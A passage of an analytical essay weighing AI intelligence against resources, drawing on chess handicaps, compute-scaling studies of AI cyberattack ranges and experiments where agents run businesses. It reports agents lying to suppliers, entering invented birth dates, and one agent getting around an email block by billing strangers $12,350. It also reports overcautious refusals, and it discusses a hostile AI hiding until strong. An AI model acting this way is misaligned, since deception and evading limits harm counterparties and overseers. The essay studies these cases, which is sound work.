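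The same skill can therefore help a lot or hardly at all, depending on how many options the player has left. This supports the view that a shortage of other inputs can make intelligence useless. But skilled play also delays the point where this happens, and Leela never reaches that point against most people.

### Does this say anything about AI in the world?

titotal ran the experiment in response to Robert Miles, who had compared fighting a superintelligence to playing a grandmaster, against whom an amateur can't expect to win. titotal's answer was that an amateur can win with an extra queen. Against Leela, that amateur would almost certainly lose at blitz. The experiment had mistaken one program's weakness for a limit on what skill can do, and similar tests of today's AI agents could make the same mistake.

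In some ways, chess probably understates how well a clever agent can overcome a heavy handicap. Both players see the whole board, so neither can hide its plans by concealing pieces. They can't gain new resources except by promoting a pawn, and they can't invent better weapons or persuade the other side's pieces to defect. A program must also wait for its opponent to move, however fast it thinks. One of titotal's readers added that a hostile AI wouldn't reveal itself while it was weak, so there might be no fight until it had secured an advantage.

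Other differences between chess and the real world suggest that skill would overcome less outside chess. The rules of chess never change, and a computer can simulate a game perfectly, so Leela could easily practise hundreds of thousands of times. No one can rehearse taking over a government or a market that way. Real opponents can change the rules or call for help, and their advantage may be much larger than a queen. titotal points out that an AI caught early might depend on its opponents for electricity and computers.

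People in the real world could also use AI themselves. This would have been cheating in the Jerusalem match, but a player with an extra rook and Stockfish would be very hard for Leela to beat. The match measured skill against material when only one side had a machine. Under Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption, people could avoid that situation.

A better experiment would assign handicaps at random and fix the number of games in advance. It would separately vary the program's search, its knowledge of human mistakes and the human's time, and include rematches to measure learning. Researchers could then repeat it in a game such as StarCraft, where players gather resources and can't see everything their opponent does. They could give the AI fewer workers at the start and limit how many actions it takes per minute, so that fast clicking isn't mistaken for good judgement.

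Some of the human players should also get help from a weaker AI. titotal suggests that a less intelligent system that cooperates with people might beat a more intelligent one with fewer resources. If the stronger AI still won from a poor start, that would be much better evidence that intelligence decides the outcome than chess can provide. If the people with the weaker AI won easily, control of resources would look more important, at least while both sides have access to capable machines.

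## Whether more computing can stand in for a better model

In chess, searching more positions made Leela much stronger only when it also had a realistic model of its opponent. How much extra computing helps has wider consequences for language models. If a weak model with enough computing could match a strong one, anyone with enough money could make up for a weak model by buying more computing.

### How a finished model uses extra computing

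A model can reason for longer before it answers, writing out intermediate steps and checking them. It can also make several separate attempts at a task, or work for longer as an agent, running programs, reading the results and correcting its mistakes.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *More compute, more capability* calls computing serial when it goes into one long attempt and parallel when it goes into many short ones. Long attempts eventually exceed the amount of text a model can consider at once. The usual remedy is compaction, in which the model summarizes its earlier work and continues from the summary.

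If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 5 percent chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, twenty attempts raise the chance of at least one success to 64 percent, but more attempts don't help if the model has no chance of solving it. Someone also has to recognize the successful attempt, which is easy when the attempts are programs that can be tested but hard when they are twenty conflicting medical opinions.

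### A bigger budget or a newer model

*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (Folkerts, Payne and colleagues, 2026) compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where researchers can test attacks without touching real systems. One imitates a company's network and takes 32 steps to complete, and the other imitates an industrial control system and takes seven.

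Each tenfold increase in tokens raised performance by about the same amount, and the gains had not levelled off at 100 million tokens. Going from 10 million to 100 million raised performance by up to 59 percent. With the budget fixed at 10 million tokens, the average on the company network rose from 1.7 steps for OpenAI's GPT-4o, the oldest model, to 9.8 for Anthropic's Opus 4.6, the newest.

Applying the largest gain to both models shows the most that the bigger budget could have added:

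| Model | Steps at 10 million tokens | Steps at 100 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.7 | At most 2.7 |
| Opus 4.6 | 9.8 | At most 15.6 |

Replacing GPT-4o with Opus 4.6 multiplied the number of steps by 5.8, while increasing the token budget tenfold multiplied it by at most 1.6. If each further tenfold increase gave GPT-4o one more step, it would need about eight such increases, or a hundred million times the budget, to match Opus 4.6 at 10 million tokens.

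But this doesn't show that intelligence matters more than computing, because the two changes did not cost the same. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that a 100-million-token run cost about $85 with Opus 4.6. The bigger token budget therefore cost the operator less than $85 extra per run, while developing a new model costs far more. Some of that money pays for training compute, so the better model also comes partly from resources.

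Equal token budgets can also cost very different amounts. The same 100 million tokens cost $1.19 with the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro, about a seventieth of the price.

Another problem is that some steps take longer than others. The best single run completed 22 of the 32 steps, or 69 percent, but these would have taken a human expert only about 6 of an estimated 14 hours, or 43 percent. Opus 4.6's average of 9.8 steps may therefore be much less than a third of the work. Newer models may also know more about computer security, so their lead may not be due to better reasoning alone. On the industrial system, even the most recent models averaged only 1.2 to 1.4 of the seven steps.

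Within months, later models completed the company network. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. No model AISI tested completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens, so success required both a better model and a large budget.

### Where extra computing stops helping

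McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of work in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They ran six models, three successive releases each from Anthropic and OpenAI, on five benchmarks, with the same software and up to 30 million tokens per run. They also reanalysed earlier results from two sets of security tests with budgets of up to 100 million tokens, bringing the total to twelve models.

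In the main experiment, each model worked on every task ten times and could submit up to 999 answers per run. In half of the runs it learned whether each answer was right, and in the other half it learned only that the software had saved its answer. A run also ended if the model gave essentially the same answer three times in a row.

The next table shows how much the average score on each benchmark rose when the budget increased from the top of its usual range to this study's limit. Dividing that rise by the base-10 logarithm of the budget ratio gives the gain per tenfold increase in budget, which makes the benchmarks easier to compare.

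| Benchmark | Increase in tokens | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (tasks on a computer) | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
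| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

TerminalBench seems to gain little from more tokens only because its usual budget was already close to the limit. All six models were still improving when they ran out. On HealthBench, even 600 times as many tokens or more made almost no difference. The FrontierMath figure is the least certain because it comes from only twelve problems and varied a lot between models.

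McFadyen and colleagues suggest that extra computing helps most when a model can search, test its ideas and revise them. For example, an agent that writes a program can run it and see whether it fails, but a model that answers a medical question usually gets no such feedback, so longer reasoning may only make it more confident in its first answer.

Feedback can be as important as the amount of computing. On Humanity's Last Exam, with the same models and token limit, repeated submissions added 25.2 points when the models were told whether each answer was right, but only 9.3 when they were not.

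The scoring was generous, however, because a run counted as a success if any answer was right, even if the model later replaced it with a wrong one. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer in runs without feedback, success rates fell on most benchmarks. Someone without an answer key would therefore gain less from repeated attempts than these results suggest.

Splitting the budget calls for the same caution. With the total number of tokens fixed, and one correct answer in ten runs counted as a success, ten short runs scored 61 percent on Humanity's Last Exam, compared with 42 percent for one long run. On FrontierMath the gap was only 65 to 62.5 percent, because short runs often ended before the model had made much progress. Splitting the budget lowered some of the newest models' FrontierMath scores, since they could make better use of one long run.

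### Longer tasks need more tokens

AISI also compared how many tokens AI agents need to complete a task with how long skilled people take. It used 78 of its own security tasks and 211 software tasks from METR, an organization that measures the length of tasks AI can complete. For each task, AISI took the successful run that used the fewest tokens.

The number of tokens rose roughly as a power of the time a person takes to do the task, with an exponent between 0.7 and 1.0. A task that takes a person ten times as long would therefore need between five and ten times as many tokens. Individual tasks varied a lot around this trend.

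AISI's rule of thumb is that a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, a one-hour task millions, and a week's work billions. But these numbers rise much faster than the exponent implies. Even with an exponent of 1, a one-hour task would need only 60 times as many tokens as a one-minute task, not a thousand times. The rule of thumb may describe typical runs rather than those that use the fewest tokens, and is best treated as very rough.

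Some separate evidence supports the largest figure. In MirrorCode, a test by the research group Epoch AI, models rebuild existing programs from scratch. AISI reports that one recent model used up to a billion tokens on work that would have taken an engineer weeks.

Long tasks need more tokens, so a tight token budget cuts them off first. A model may then seem unable to do a long task when it has only run out of tokens.

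### Why newer models gain more from a bigger budget

AISI estimated the length of security task, in human working time, that models complete 80 percent of the time. It did this at two budgets, one of them twenty times the other:

| | 2.5 million tokens | 50 million tokens | Gain from the bigger budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| One recent model | 40 minutes | 4 hours | 6-fold |
| The best models | 2 hours | 14 hours | 7-fold |
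| Gain from the better model | 3-fold | 3.5-fold | |

The gains from intelligence and computing roughly multiply here. A better model alone gives a 3-fold gain and a bigger computing budget alone gives a 6-fold gain. Together they give a 21-fold gain, close to the 18-fold that multiplying them would predict. The same extra budget adds a little over 3 hours for the weaker model and 12 hours for the best ones.

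This resembles the production function with an elasticity of 1, where neither input caps output and each makes the other more valuable. The exact numbers are uncertain, especially the 14 hours, because the longest task in AISI's set in May 2026 was 12 hours. The pattern also doesn't hold everywhere, since extra tokens barely improved any model's score on HealthBench.

To explain the larger gains, McFadyen and colleagues separated three kinds of improvement. Newer models solved a wider range of tasks on all six benchmarks in the analysis, solved them more consistently on five, and used fewer tokens on only four. So newer models gain more from a large budget mainly because they can use it to solve tasks that older models rarely or never solve, and only partly because they waste fewer tokens.

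AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the security company Irregular, suggests why older models gained less from more tokens. Many of them lost track of what they had done, could not recover from failures and planned badly over long periods. Extra tokens mostly made their failures more expensive. Newer models can detect that an approach has failed and try another, so they can still make progress after millions of tokens.

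Even with newer models, raising the token budget for each attempt eventually becomes wasteful. AISI and Irregular calculated the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. As the budget grows, this cost falls at first, because very short runs almost never finish a hard task. It then rises, because the extra tokens mostly prolong runs in which the model has already made a fatal mistake.

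### The exchange rate between training and inference

A developer can also trade training compute against inference compute. In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) estimated how much of one can replace a given amount of the other. Ruiloba Portilla did this work during a fellowship with the governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The team wants an international agreement to prohibit training runs above a certain size, which would achieve less if developers could easily make up for the limit with inference compute.

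Ruiloba Portilla found that making up for a tenfold cut in training compute takes about 25 times as much inference compute.

The estimate comes from a single benchmark of difficult science questions, GPQA Diamond. Models trained with about 10^24 operations needed 1.6 million tokens to score 70 percent, while models trained with ten times as much computing needed 111,300. That is a 14-fold difference, or about 1.2 orders of magnitude rather than 1.4.

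These figures are also counts of tokens, not of computing. A model trained with less computing is usually smaller, so it needs less computing for each token. If the model with ten times the training compute is about three times as large, the 14-fold difference in tokens is less than a fivefold difference in computing. The true exchange rate could therefore be much more favourable than 25 to 1.

An older analysis gives a wider range. Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in *Trading off compute in training and inference*, compared techniques such as searching through moves in a board game and generating many answers to a programming problem. They expected the trade to depend on the task:

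| Kind of task | Cut in training compute | Increase in inference compute |
|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks | 10-fold | 10- to 100-fold |
| Tasks that split into easier parts | 100-fold | 100- to 1,000-fold |
| Tasks with answers that are cheap to check | 1,000- to 10,000-fold | 100,000- to 1,000,000-fold |

When answers are easy to check, each tenfold cut in training compute still takes just as much extra computing at run time to offset, but the trade can go much further. For example, a model can generate a million attempts at a formal proof, and a computer can discard all the wrong ones. Villalobos and Atkinson excluded language tasks that need specific facts, presumably because thinking for longer can't supply a fact the model never learned.

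Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* gives the exchange rate in the other direction, estimating that 10 times the inference compute is often worth 3 to 10 times the training compute. This estimate agrees with the others but isn't independent of them, because it relies partly on Villalobos and Atkinson.

Extra inference compute seems to be a better substitute for training when a small model can already nearly do the task than when the task is harder. Ruiloba Portilla compared two OpenAI models released on the same day, the larger trained with nine times as much compute. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained about five times as much from each extra token. On tau2-bench, which tests customer-service agents, the smaller model gained more per token, perhaps because it could already nearly do the tasks.

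The trade also has a limit. Ruiloba Portilla found that scores stopped rising after a certain number of tokens in every period studied, although that number was usually higher for newer models. Epoch AI's *Train once deploy many AI and increasing returns* similarly says the trade works only within a limited span, often a few orders of magnitude.

Even within that span, the better choice depends on how often people will use the model. Suppose training costs $100 million and each task then costs $1. Cutting training compute tenfold saves $90 million, but at Ruiloba Portilla's exchange rate between training and inference, each task then costs $25. The extra $24 per task uses up the saving after 3.75 million tasks, so training the better model is cheaper for a company with many millions of customers, but a laboratory with one important problem would spend less by paying for extra inference.

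Costs also fall quickly. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on a common set of tests falls by a median of 73-fold a year, although the estimates vary enormously. At that rate, a 25-fold increase in cost would disappear in about nine months. But part of the fall comes from better models that need fewer tokens, rather than from cheaper computing.

### The hardest simulated network

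In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* described a much harder test called Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong protections and no planted way in. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI spent five months building it and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it.

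Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the number of successful runs, and Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives the times.

| OpenAI model | Successes in completed runs | Median cost | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | $429 | 42.6 hours |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | $168 | 15.4 hours |

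GPT-5.6 Sol had come close to finishing the older 32-step network, but it never solved this one. A much larger budget or help from a person might have let it succeed, but its failures give no basis for estimating how much more it would have needed. The better of the two Astra models did the same job for about 60 percent less money. A better model can therefore save computing on tasks that both models can do, and make other tasks possible at a price many people could afford.

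A setup error also affected these results. It let the models reach internal systems that they should have had to break into first, although they still had no passwords. We therefore can't tell how often the Astra models would have succeeded from outside. The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol is more reliable, provided that that model had the same access.

The models also faced only automatic protection, with no security team to investigate alarms or disconnect a suspicious machine. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took more than 15 hours, which would have given such a team time to react. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally stop the models from helping with attacks, and the network was small and had no real users.

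Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* suggests that defenders would make a difference. GPT-6 Astra was much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at finding and exploiting weaknesses, but hardly any better at avoiding detection, with a success rate of 52 percent compared with Sol's 51 percent. Irregular also saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre nevertheless thinks it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own. Help Net Security reports that the centre does not take the test as proof that the models could evade a capable security team. AISI plans to run future models from both outside and inside the network, which would measure how much inside access helps. Adding a security team to some of the runs would show how much the lack of opponents had helped the models.

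## Whether a capable system can build resources from a small start

Much of the dispute over whether a capable AI system can acquire the resources it lacks is about growth rates. Suppose one agent starts with $1,000 and doubles its money every month, while a less capable rival starts with $1 million and gains 10 percent a month. The first agent is ahead after twelve months. If both gained 10 percent a month, the rival would always be a thousand times richer.

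The more reliably intelligence turns a little money into a lot, the less starting resources predict who ends up with the most. Since 2025 several companies have given AI agents small sums and let them trade.

### Bargaining with a better model

In December 2025, Anthropic set up a week-long market where AI agents traded second-hand goods on behalf of its employees. According to Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees each received a $100 budget and told Claude, the company's AI, what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how to bargain. Their agents then made offers and closed deals without consulting them. In the version where employees carried out the deals, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

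Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel. In two of them, everyone had Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Because assignment was random and each person kept the same goods and instructions throughout, this is a fairly clean test of what a better model adds.

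Comparing prices for the same item across the four versions gives these differences:

| With Opus instead of Haiku | Difference per item | Share of the mean price ($20.05) | Share of the median price ($12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sellers received | $2.68 more | 13% | 22% |
| Buyers paid | $2.45 less | 12% | 20% |

People with Opus also completed about two more deals each. In one case, Haiku sold a broken folding bike for $38, and Opus sold the same bike to the same buyer for $65. The averages may overstate Opus's bargaining skill because, as Anthropic notes, Opus may also have been better at finding good opportunities.

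The participants barely noticed a difference between the two models. On a scale where 4 meant a fair deal, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had each model once, 17 preferred what they got with Opus and 11 preferred what they got with Haiku, a split that could easily be due to chance.

Some participants told their agents to bargain hard, which had no statistically significant effect on prices or on the chance of a sale. Anthropic concludes that the model mattered much more than the instructions, but the results are also consistent with tough instructions saving buyers as much as the better model did. Buyers who asked for hard bargaining paid an estimated $0.56 more, and the reported significance level implies a margin of error of about $4 either way.

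Nobody resold anything in Project Deal, but a 12 percent advantage could grow quickly if an agent reinvested. A dealer who bought at $2.45 below the mean price and sold at $2.68 above it would make 29 percent on each resale, and ten resales in a row would multiply the money about 13-fold. However, a dealer would soon run out of colleagues with things to sell. The better prices also came at the expense of the people on the other side of the deal, so nobody would have the advantage if everyone used Opus.

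### A year with a vending machine

Andon Labs, a company that tests how well AI agents run businesses, does allow reinvestment in its simulation *Vending-Bench 2*. An agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a simulated year. The machine costs $2 a day, and the agent must find suppliers, negotiate by email, set prices and restock. Suppliers may overcharge, deliver late or go out of business, and customers may demand refunds. The score is the final bank balance, averaged over several runs.

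Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could reach roughly $63,000, according to Epoch AI. The best balance by mid-November 2026 was about a quarter of that, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). The table also includes results from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

| Player | Final balance | Multiple of the $500 start |
|---|---|---|
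| Strong human strategy (estimate) | About $63,000 | 126 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $16,484 | 33 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | 31 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | 29 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | 22 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $9,628 | 19 |
| Grok 4.3 | $35 | 0.07 |

All the models started with the same money and the same machine, but one lost nearly all of the money and another multiplied it 33-fold. This is good evidence that the model matters a great deal in this setting. The top two are too close to rank because GPT-6 Astra's average has a margin of error of about $1,000.

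General ability doesn't fully explain the ranking. Claude Fable 5.2 is one of the strongest public models, but it came twelfth. 新智元 reports that Fable 5.2 recognized the test, remembered a paper about it, and suspected that bankrupt suppliers and complaining customers were traps. It placed orders too small for wholesale prices and paid about 40 percent more than necessary for the same goods. Andon Labs thinks this caution explains only part of the low score.

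The $500 also excludes the fees for running the model, which for a simulated year are $810 with GPT-6 Astra and $104 with GPT-6 Sol. If we count those fees as part of the starting money, Astra's multiple falls from 31 to about 12 and Sol's from 29 to about 24, so the cheaper model's multiple is about twice as high.

Some of the profits came from lying. Andon Labs found that Claude Opus 5.5 once multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged those lower prices. Another supplier matched a quote that Opus had made up. Real suppliers can stop dealing with a customer they catch lying, so these gains might not last outside a simulation. But lying wasn't necessary for a high score, since GPT-6 Astra got one and Andon Labs never found it lying.

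Competition also reduced profits. Andon Labs put GPT-6 Sol, Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 at the same location, each with its own machine. Sol still made the most, but its average balance fell to $10,530, 27 percent less than when it ran alone. Opus's balance fell by 12 percent and Grok's by 25 percent.

### Shops with real customers

Andon Labs and Anthropic also tried this with a real fridge. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the first phase, in which Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers, and it lost money.

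Many of Claudius's mistakes had little to do with a shortage of capital. One customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, and Claudius promised only to keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than they cost. After a customer pointed out that nearly all its customers were Anthropic employees, it agreed to scrap its discount codes, but offered them again within days.

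The second phase went better. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that weeks with a loss largely disappeared as the business expanded to New York and London. But Anthropic had changed a lot at once:

- Newer models replaced Sonnet 3.7.
- Claudius got a web browser, a customer database and a record of what each item had cost.
- New instructions made it check prices and delivery times before quoting them.
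- It gained an AI manager and an AI colleague that designed merchandise.
- Andon Labs bought a laser engraver, which made it much easier to sell metal cubes at a profit.

Customers had also grown tired of pressing for discounts, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the better models. Anthropic rates the mandatory checks among the most useful changes and suspects the AI manager may have done more harm than good. The manager cut discounts by about 80 percent, but it tripled refunds and approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them.

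Less friendly customers could still ruin the business. When Anthropic let Wall Street Journal journalists test the system with $1,000 to start, it ordered a PlayStation 5, wine and a live fish, and lost its money, according to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*.

By August 2025, Andon Labs had seven vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies, according to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). Their sales totaled more than $14,000, or only about $2,000 a machine before costs. Co-founder Lukas Petersson told Fortune (2026) that a year after the vending experiment began, he didn't think humans could do much better. Petersson has a stake in the technology, and engineers had spent a year helping to achieve that result.

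Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) describes a larger business that Andon Labs has since set up, a San Francisco shop called Andon Market managed by Luna, an agent based on Claude. Luna received $100,000, a company credit card and responsibility for two human employees. The founders had already signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, or $270,000 in total, so the landlord is relying on Andon Labs rather than on Luna's starting money. The founders also say they are not trying to maximize profit.

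Another agent, Mona, runs a café in Stockholm. Distill Intelligence reports sales of 44,000 Swedish kronor and a loss on one event, so the café's overall profit is unclear. The shops and cafés show that an AI can manage a business people have set up for it, but they are much weaker evidence that it could have obtained the business on its own.

### Starting a business from nothing

Make Me a Million-Bench, which Andon Labs published on 5 December 2026, comes closer to that question. Three models each started five real businesses with $1,000 per business and had to come up with the ideas themselves. Faisal explains the rules in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (2026). Each business had a bank account, a debit card, card payments, a website and email. The agents could not send unsolicited messages, and they had to deliver within 24 hours. After 77 hours, all fifteen businesses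 had lost money:

| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business | Share of the stake left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 | 91% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 | 80% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 | 74% |

GPT-6.2 Astra came first by doing very little. It spent only $65 per business on advertising and interpreted the delivery rule so strictly that it turned away paying customers. Andon Labs attributes the model's decision to do so little more to pessimism than to data, according to 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026).

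The ranking is also fragile. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* lists a loss for each business, and one business, which sold funeral programmes, accounts for half of Fable's total loss. With only five businesses per model, the gap between Astra and Fable could easily be chance.

All twelve sales came through Google Ads. Fable turned 1.7 percent of clicks into purchases, while Faisal gives about 4 percent as typical for businesses run by people. At that rate, with the same clicks and prices, Fable would have taken in about $940 more. Its total loss was $1,013, so the higher rate alone would not have made these businesses profitable in three days, even if the extra orders had cost nothing to fulfil. Few human founders make a profit that quickly either.

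An earlier experiment with looser rules went worse. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) reports that seven agents each received $300, an unlocked computer and 72 hours to make as much money as they could. Their only revenue was $5 that one agent paid itself. Their combined balance fell from $2,100 to $1,740, and running the models cost about $2,800 on top of that.

Several of them tried to make up for a lack of customers with volume. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 sent so many emails that its providers blocked it. It then switched to invoices, which the payment company would deliver, and billed strangers $12,350 for work they had not ordered. This got around the email block, but Qwen still had no one who wanted to pay. Bottleneck Labs stopped the run and cancelled the invoices.

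In the Vending-Bench 2 simulation, two of the models, Fable 5.2 and GPT-5.6 Sol, each multiplied their money about 19-fold. With real money, Fable lost a fifth of its stake, and GPT-5.6 Sol sent 20 sales messages and got no replies. This comparison is rough and exaggerates the difference, because the simulated businesses ran for a year and the real ones for about three days. But the simulated agents also started with a vending machine that customers already walked past, while the agents running real businesses had to persuade strangers to visit an unfamiliar website.

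### What people still supplied

Every agent that handled real money relied on people for more than the money itself. Some of these contributions are things an agent could buy with its profits, but others are not:

| What people supplied | Example | Could the agent buy it? |
|---|---|---|
| Legal identity | Andon Labs signed Luna's lease | No, a person or company has to act for it |
| Premises | Anthropic provided space in its office | Yes, if someone can sign for it |
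| Physical labour | Andon Labs restocked the fridges | Yes, and Claudius was told of an hourly fee |
| Goodwill | Anthropic's staff kept shopping with an AI that made mistakes | Only slowly, by serving customers well |

Legal identity requirements caused problems even online. In Make Me a Million-Bench, GPT-6.2 Astra refused to accept websites' terms of service on behalf of its businesses and asked for human help 21 times. Gemini 4 Neon needed less help but twice entered an invented date of birth on a form, which Fable 5.2 refused to do. An honest agent may therefore acquire resources more slowly than an equally capable dishonest one, unless someone signs on its behalf.

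People also prevented some expensive mistakes. In Project Vend, an employee pointed out that an onion contract Claudius was about to make was illegal under a 1958 US law. Another told it that the $10 an hour it had offered a security guard was below California's minimum wage. Claudius also had no authority to hire anyone.

One willing partner with a registered company, such as the AI's owner, could sign the lease, open the account and hire the staff, much as a single helper is enough in Yudkowsky's scenario. So lacking a legal identity is a serious obstacle only for an AI that nobody wants to help. Goodwill is harder to get because each customer decides separately whether to buy.

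### Whether larger stakes would grow as fast

The growth in the best Vending-Bench 2 result can't be extrapolated over many years, because a vending machine can only sell so many drinks. At that rate, a 33-fold increase every year, $500 would become about $20 billion after five years. Suppose the most the machine can earn in a year is $62,500, the profit in Andon Labs' estimate for a strong human strategy. Someone who starts with $500 then ends the year with 126 times as much ($63,000), while someone who starts with $50,000 ends with only 2.25 times as much ($112,500).

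To keep growing, the agent would have to buy more machines, then find new locations, then enter other businesses. It would use up the best opportunities first, and bigger profits would attract competitors and more scrutiny from banks and regulators. But more capital would also help it get wholesale prices and survive a bad month. Which effect is stronger probably depends on the business.

Managing a larger company also takes different skills. Researchers at Princeton University built CEO-Bench, a simulation in which an agent starts a software company with $1 million and no customers and runs it for 500 days. The Decoder's *Only three AI models finished above starting capital* reports that most models went bankrupt and that a simple set of fixed rules beat nearly all of them. The German blog post *CEO-Bench* gives a theoretical maximum of about $2.2 billion, so the agents had plenty of room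 to grow the company.

GPT-5.5 started CEO-Bench with $1 million and was one of the two models that most consistently stayed above that amount, but it did not reliably make a profit. On Vending-Bench 2, it had turned $500 into $7,524, a 15-fold gain. The two simulations differ in much more than the starting stake. Selling software involves research, advertising and long delays before revenue arrives, so GPT-5.5 might have struggled at CEO-Bench with any amount of money.

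To separate the effects, researchers would have to vary the model and the stake independently in the same kind of business. They could describe the results with

W = A·S^b

where S is the starting money and W is the money at the end. A measures how well a given model does, and b measures how its results change with the stake. If b is 1, every stake grows by the same factor, and a richer owner with the same model stays ahead in proportion. If b is 0.5, a stake 100 times as large ends up only 10 times as large, so poorer agents catch up, but growth also slows as they get richer. If b is above 1, the rich pull away.

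A reasonable version would use three models that clearly differ in ability and stakes of $1,000, $10,000 and $100,000, with the stakes assigned at random. Every agent would have the same tools, legal help and prices for human labour, and would pay for its own computing. With twenty businesses for each combination of model and stake, the stakes would total about $6.7 million, some of which the researchers should get back. The businesses should run for at least a year, since a three-day run mostly measures the cost of advertising. Teams of people should also run some businesses for comparison, because otherwise a loss might only mean that the market was bad.

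If the strongest model with $1,000 regularly finished ahead of the weakest with $100,000, starting resources would matter much less than many people think. They would matter more if the final ranking mostly followed the starting money. The researchers could also give half the agents a well-known brand name to trade under. A large gain from the name alone would suggest that the agents had mainly lacked customers' trust.

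## Whether smarter AI can speed up AI research on fixed hardware

AI researchers come up with ideas, then run experiments on chips to find out which ones work. Capable AI systems could add an enormous amount of thinking long before anyone built more chips, so forecasts of AI progress depend heavily on how much that thinking could achieve with existing chips.

If AI systems that are better at research can make up for a fixed stock of chips, they will build even better AI researchers, and each advance can speed up the next. But if experiments need ever more chips, the growth in chip supply limits how fast research can progress. Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI computing capacity doubles about every seven months. Even at that pace, changes that might take months if AI sped up its own research would take years.

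### The feedback loop and its threshold

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) considers what would happen if AI systems could do every task in AI research but the number of chips stayed the same. AI could still improve through better software, which here includes training methods, data and the tools around a model. Forethought estimates that the efficiency of AI software doubles about every six months.

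More efficient software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, but each improvement also tends to be harder to find than the last. Forethought illustrates this with a toy model in which each AI researcher writes one paper a month. The first two papers double efficiency, so the chips can then run two AI researchers instead of one. What happens next depends on how many papers each further doubling takes:

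| AI researchers | Papers needed, if the number triples each time | Months | Papers needed, if it grows 1.5-fold each time | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |

Progress slows toward a halt when the number of papers triples, but when the number grows only 1.5-fold, each doubling comes sooner than the last, and all of them together take no more than eight months. Taken literally, the model implies infinite progress within eight months, though physical limits would stop it well before that.

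Forethought's returns parameter, r, is the number of times software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Each doubling of software then takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before, so progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if it is below. Suppose the first doubling takes 30 days:

| r | Length of the first five doublings, in days | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 30, 41, 55, 74, 100 | 300 days |
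| 3 | 30, 19, 12, 7.6, 4.8 | 73 days |

In both cases, software becomes about 32 times better. Forethought thinks the slower case is roughly comparable to a year of recent AI progress, including the gains from hardware. So AI could still change a great deal in the first year even if it falls short of the threshold.

Epoch AI's central estimate of r for image recognition is 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Its estimates for other kinds of software run from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Forethought estimates 1 to 4 after allowing for improvements that these figures leave out.

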